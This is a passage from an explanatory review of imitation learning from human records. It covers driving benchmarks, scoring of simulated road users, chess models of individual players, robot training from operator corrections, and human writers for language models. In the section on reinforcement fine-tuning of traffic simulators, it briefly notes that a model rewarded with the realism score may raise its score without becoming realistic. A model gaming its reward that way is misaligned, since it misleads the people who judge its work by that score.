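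In the table, a failure is a segment in which the learner hits something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance the learner covers as a percentage of the human driver's, measured over all segments. The "hard" training data are the most difficult 10% of a separate set of 4 million segments.

| Learner | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, all segments (%) | Progress (%) |
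|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 6.4 million, all kinds | 9.74 | 4.35 | 99.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 400,000 hard | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.06 |
| MGAIL | 400,000 hard | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.57 |
| SAC | 400,000 hard | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.05 |
| BC-SAC | 400,000 hard | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.63 |

Behaviour cloning did better when trained on 400,000 hard segments than on 16 times as many ordinary ones. With only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, its failure rate on the hardest tests rose again, to 7.66%. Both the mix of situations and the amount of data therefore mattered.

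The paper's main claim is that BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest 1% of segments, a difference of about 19 in 1,200 test segments. Over all segments, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL and covered less distance, so part of its advantage on the hard ones may come from driving more cautiously. Adding a small reward for progress increased the distance considerably with little loss of safety.

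Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures from each of these two learners by type. MGAIL clipped another object in 16 of its failures, and BC-SAC in 8. The researchers suggest that imitation has no explicit penalty for a slight collision, so a policy that touches another car can still look very similar to the human driver's. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, another road user ran into the learner's car. The other road users in this simulator replay their recorded movements, so they cannot brake when the learner does something the original driver did not.

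### Scoring simulated road users

A simulator with road users that react needs a model of how people drive, and the target is then the whole population of drivers. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores such models on a fixed log. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Start from a recorded scene and simulate the next 8 seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users in each version.
2. For each road user and moment, make a histogram of the 32 simulated values of a feature such as speed.
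3. Find the probability that this histogram gives to the value in the recording, and take its negative logarithm.
4. Repeat this for nine features, then combine the results into a weighted average.

If a real car was travelling at 30 to 35 km/h, and 8 of the 32 simulated cars were too, the probability is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.39. The official realism score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

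Each scene has only one recorded outcome, so one scene cannot show whether the simulated distribution is right. Over many scenes, though, the true distribution scores best on average, as it does under the logarithmic loss in training. If 70% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left, a simulator that sends 70% of cars left has an average penalty of 0.61, against 1.39 for one that sends 99% left.

Because people vary, even a perfect simulator would give the recorded behaviour a probability below 1, so a score of 0.75 may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. The score also uses a separate histogram for each of the nine features, so a simulator can match the distributions of speeds and distances without matching which speeds occur with which distances.

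*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a simulator that uses a built-in traffic model instead of a large learned one, scored 0.653 on the 2024 challenge. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives scores for three learned models. One trained by driving among copies of itself, without being kept close to human behaviour, scored 0.68. Adding a term that favours human-like driving raised this to 0.725, and more human data then made little difference. SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest score at 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

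Real drivers rarely collide within 8 seconds, so SMART's extra collisions are failures of realism as well as of driving. SMART can still score higher on realism because collisions are only one of the nine features, and good scores on the others can outweigh them. The score also covers only a selected subset of road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) supplements it with the rate of abnormal events among all moving road users.

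### Practising without a human to ask

Simulated road users that learn only from recordings also suffer from compounding errors, so recent work trains them further on their own simulated runs. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds reinforcement learning after two stages of imitation. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the challenge's realism score as the reward, modified to give the model more frequent and less noisy feedback. It reports more realistic traffic than imitation from recordings alone.

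Like DAgger, this method lets the learner reach its own states, but no person says what to do in them. Suppose a simulated car brakes early and the cars behind it form a queue. The log records how the drivers behaved when nobody braked early, but not what they would have done in the queue. The reward can discourage queues if they are rare in the recordings, but it cannot show how people behave in one.

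The realism score is also a less convincing test when it is used as the reward, because a model may learn to raise its score in ways that have little to do with realism. Separate measures, such as the rate of abnormal events, then become more useful.

### Chess players of a given strength

Chess archives are also fixed logs, but they have two advantages over driving logs. The board position is almost the whole state, so the learner gets nearly all the information the player had, and each move is recorded with the player's account name.

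*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that predicts the move a person would play instead of looking for the best one. It consists of nine networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million online games. Chess programs normally search through possible continuations before they move, but Maia's designers left search out because it made the predictions worse. A later version, Maia-2, uses one network that takes the player's rating group as an input.

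These models estimate the behaviour of a rating group, so their estimates combine variation within each player and variation between players. Imitating one player requires records of that player's own games, and the number of games needed depends on the method.

According to Tang and colleagues, an earlier attempt by McIlroy-Young and colleagues to adapt Maia to individual players improved on the original model only for players with about 5,000 games. With 1,000 games, the adapted model was worse than the original. A typical person would take about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done so.

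### What a population model adds

A simple calculation shows how information about other people can reduce these numbers. Suppose players choose a certain type of move half the time on average, and individual players' rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The between-player variance B is then 0.01, and the within-player variance W is 0.24. The best estimate for one player with k recorded choices is a weighted average of that player's own rate and the population's, with the player's own rate receiving a weight of

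B / (B + W/k).

With six recorded choices, the player's own rate has an error variance of 0.24/6 = 0.04 and a weight of 0.2 in the combined estimate, whose error variance is 0.008. Without the population average, the same precision would require 30 recorded choices.

Tang and colleagues' method, Maia4All, applies a similar idea to a neural network:

1. Choose the most active players at each of 11 rating levels as prototypes. Give each one an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the player, and train these together with Maia-2 to predict the prototypes' moves.
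2. Train a second network to recognise which prototype played a given set of moves.
3. For a new player, use the second network to find the most similar prototypes, and average their embeddings.
4. Adjust this average to fit the new player's own games, without changing the rest of the model.

The table shows the percentage of moves that each version predicted correctly for players who were not prototypes.

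| Version | 20 games (%) | 500 games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the rating | 51.46 | 51.46 |
| Maia-2, adapted directly to the player | 51.89 | 51.95 |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from the player's rating | 52.49 | 53.08 |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from similar players | 53.22 | 53.65 |

Twenty games gave 80% of the improvement from 500 games. Step 4 changes only a short list of numbers, which helps when data are scarce. Adjusting the whole model instead gave 52.97% with 20 games and 53.95% with 500.

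Tang and colleagues call this 250 times more efficient than the earlier method (5,000 divided by 20). That figure counts only the new player's games, not the games needed for each prototype, which *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) puts at around 2,500. Tang and colleagues also did not test the two methods side by side. They relied on published results for the earlier method, which used a different base model.

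The test covered 110 players, ten at each rating level, with 2,048 positions each. Tang and colleagues simulated newcomers by hiding most of the games of players with longer histories, but these regular players may be more consistent than people who have played only 20 games. The prototypes also have to represent the people who will use the system, because taking them only from weak, average or strong players reduced accuracy. The data exclude positions where either player had less than 30 seconds left. This removes rushed moves, which a program that teaches chess doesn't need but one meant to play like a person in a fast game should reproduce.

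### Recognisable players, unpredictable moves

Maia4All's second network picked the right player out of 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time from about 20 games, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. Players therefore differ in consistent ways, but knowing the player raised the accuracy of predicting a single move by less than two percentage points. Small differences in how often people make certain choices can identify a player across 800 positions, but they don't help much in predicting the next move.

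Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has the right distribution. If a player picks one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always ranks the first move highest is right 60% of the time, whether it gives that move a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticises current evaluations because move accuracy misses the natural variability of human decisions.

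Perplexity is better in this respect because it depends on the probability the model gave to the move actually played. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is that probability. In the test with 20 games, Maia4All improved it from 4.53 to 4.30. A perplexity of 4.30 is equivalent to choosing among 4.3 equally likely moves. Even a perfect model would have a perplexity above 1, because the same player does not always make the same move in the same position.

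### Robots that learn from corrections at work

Physical Intelligence is a company developing general-purpose models that control robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how one of its models improved at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, partly from corrections by human operators. Some of the box data came from the place where the robots were to work. The model had first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. To improve it further, they repeated the following steps:

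1. Let the robot attempt the task, and have people record whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Train a network to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Use these predictions to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse than a chosen threshold. Label every human correction as good.
4. Train the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input. In use, the engineers set this input to "good".

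The score used for the labels in step 3 compares predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of movement. If the network predicts that 400 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 300 remain, the robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the score is +50. If the later prediction is 380, the score is −30. The threshold usually marks about 40% of the robot's own data as good.

The policy therefore learns from the robot's poor actions without copying them in use, because it associates them with the other label. The corrections do not go through this test and are all labelled as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but admit that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. In the *Q-OIL* study, the people making corrections were not professional operators, and their corrections often seemed no better than the robot's own actions.

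The amount of data for each task was small by the standards of driving or chess.

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | none |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round |

For varied laundry and espresso, the additional data more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. With T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by about 50% over two rounds without corrections. Amin and colleagues explain that correcting the robot became difficult once it worked nearly as fast as the person who had supplied the demonstrations.

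The robot's own experience can be enough when it already does a task well. It is unclear how much the corrections contributed in other cases, because none of the comparisons trained the same task with and without them. In a further experiment, a robot folded a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds of training. The main text says this experiment used no corrections, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for it, so it doesn't settle the question.

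The paper calls the operators experts but does not report how many there were, when they were supposed to intervene or how much they differed. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the corrections came from many people or mostly from a few, or estimate the variation between operators.

### Labelling human variation instead of removing it

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that learns from a wider mixture of fixed and interactive data, including demonstrations of varying quality, interventions, failed attempts and recordings of the 2025 model at work. Simply pooling these would teach the robot to average different strategies. Each recording therefore comes with information about its length, and people add a quality score from 1 to 5 and label any stretch that contains a mistake.

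The policy can then learn how people act when they are fast and careful and, separately, when they are slow or clumsy. In use, the engineers ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings matched or beat. The model has learned from a wide range of human behaviour, but the robot reproduces only the part the engineers prefer. To simulate its operators realistically, a company could in principle ask for each quality level as often as it occurs in the recordings.

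Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Performance kept improving as they added lower-ranked demonstrations with labels, but adding them without labels could make the robot worse. The operators, task and type of model were the same in both versions, so this is better evidence for the labels than a comparison with an older system would be. The test does not show how well the labels handle two styles that are equally fast and good, since both would have the same labels.

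The paper gives more detail about people than its predecessor did, but only about the participants in one comparison. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, tried to fold shirts using a type of robot they had not used for this task before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, against 80% for the model, which had not been trained on data of that robot folding laundry either. All ten were among the most experienced 2% of operators, which implies a pool of at least 500 people. That is far more than in any of the experiments with human teachers, but the paper does not report how much of the training data each operator supplied.

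As of October 2026, π0.7 was the latest model named in Physical Intelligence's list of releases. That month the company began a trial service that lets customers upload their own data and adapt its models. The people who teach the robots will then include customers' staff, whose skill and habits may differ from those of the company's operators.

### People who write answers for language models

A language model can also learn from demonstrations, with the question as the state and a person's written answer as the action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this kind of training for InstructGPT. OpenAI first applied behaviour cloning to a fixed set of answers by paid writers, then trained the model further on people's judgements of its own answers. Only the second stage is interactive, and it records which answers people approve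 of instead of what they would write.

As with drivers, collecting more answers from the same writers does not replace recruiting more writers if the goal is to estimate how the public behaves. If a style is used by one person in 100, there is about a 67% chance that nobody in a pool of 40 randomly chosen writers uses it. If the writers also follow the same instructions, their answers will vary less than the public's.

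The second stage can narrow the spread further. Amin and colleagues give a standard result for training that maximises reward while staying close to a reference policy. The best policy weights the reference probability of each action by exp(A/β), where A measures how good the action is and β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference. Suppose writers give two answers equally often, but raters prefer one enough for A to differ by 1. With β = 0.5, the trained model gives the preferred answer 88% of the time, even if the raters consider both answers acceptable.

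Tang and colleagues tested their two-step method on individual writers as well as chess players. They used the 100 authors with the most text in Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, as prototypes for the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, then adapted the model to other authors. With 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from an author, the prototypes reduced perplexity by less than 2%, from 16.84 to 16.55. Lower perplexity means that the model better predicts the text an author wrote. Measuring whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers requires many people's answers to the same question, which a library of books does not contain.

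### Comparing one record with another

Twenty games were enough to adapt a chess model to one player, whereas behaviour cloning still had many failures after training on 100,000 miles of driving. The chess model had already learned from a vast number of other people's games, and it had to predict moves, while the driving model had to avoid crashes. Because the people, tasks, models and measures of success all differ, no analysis of the published totals can show whether drivers are harder to imitate than chess players.

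Even within one log, people face different situations, partly because of their own choices. Strong chess players mostly meet strong opponents, so they reach positions that beginners rarely see. Part of any overall difference between the two groups' moves therefore comes from the positions. An analyst can compare the groups in positions that both have reached, but the log contains no beginners' moves for positions that only strong players reach. To learn what beginners would play there, someone would have to show them those positions and ask.
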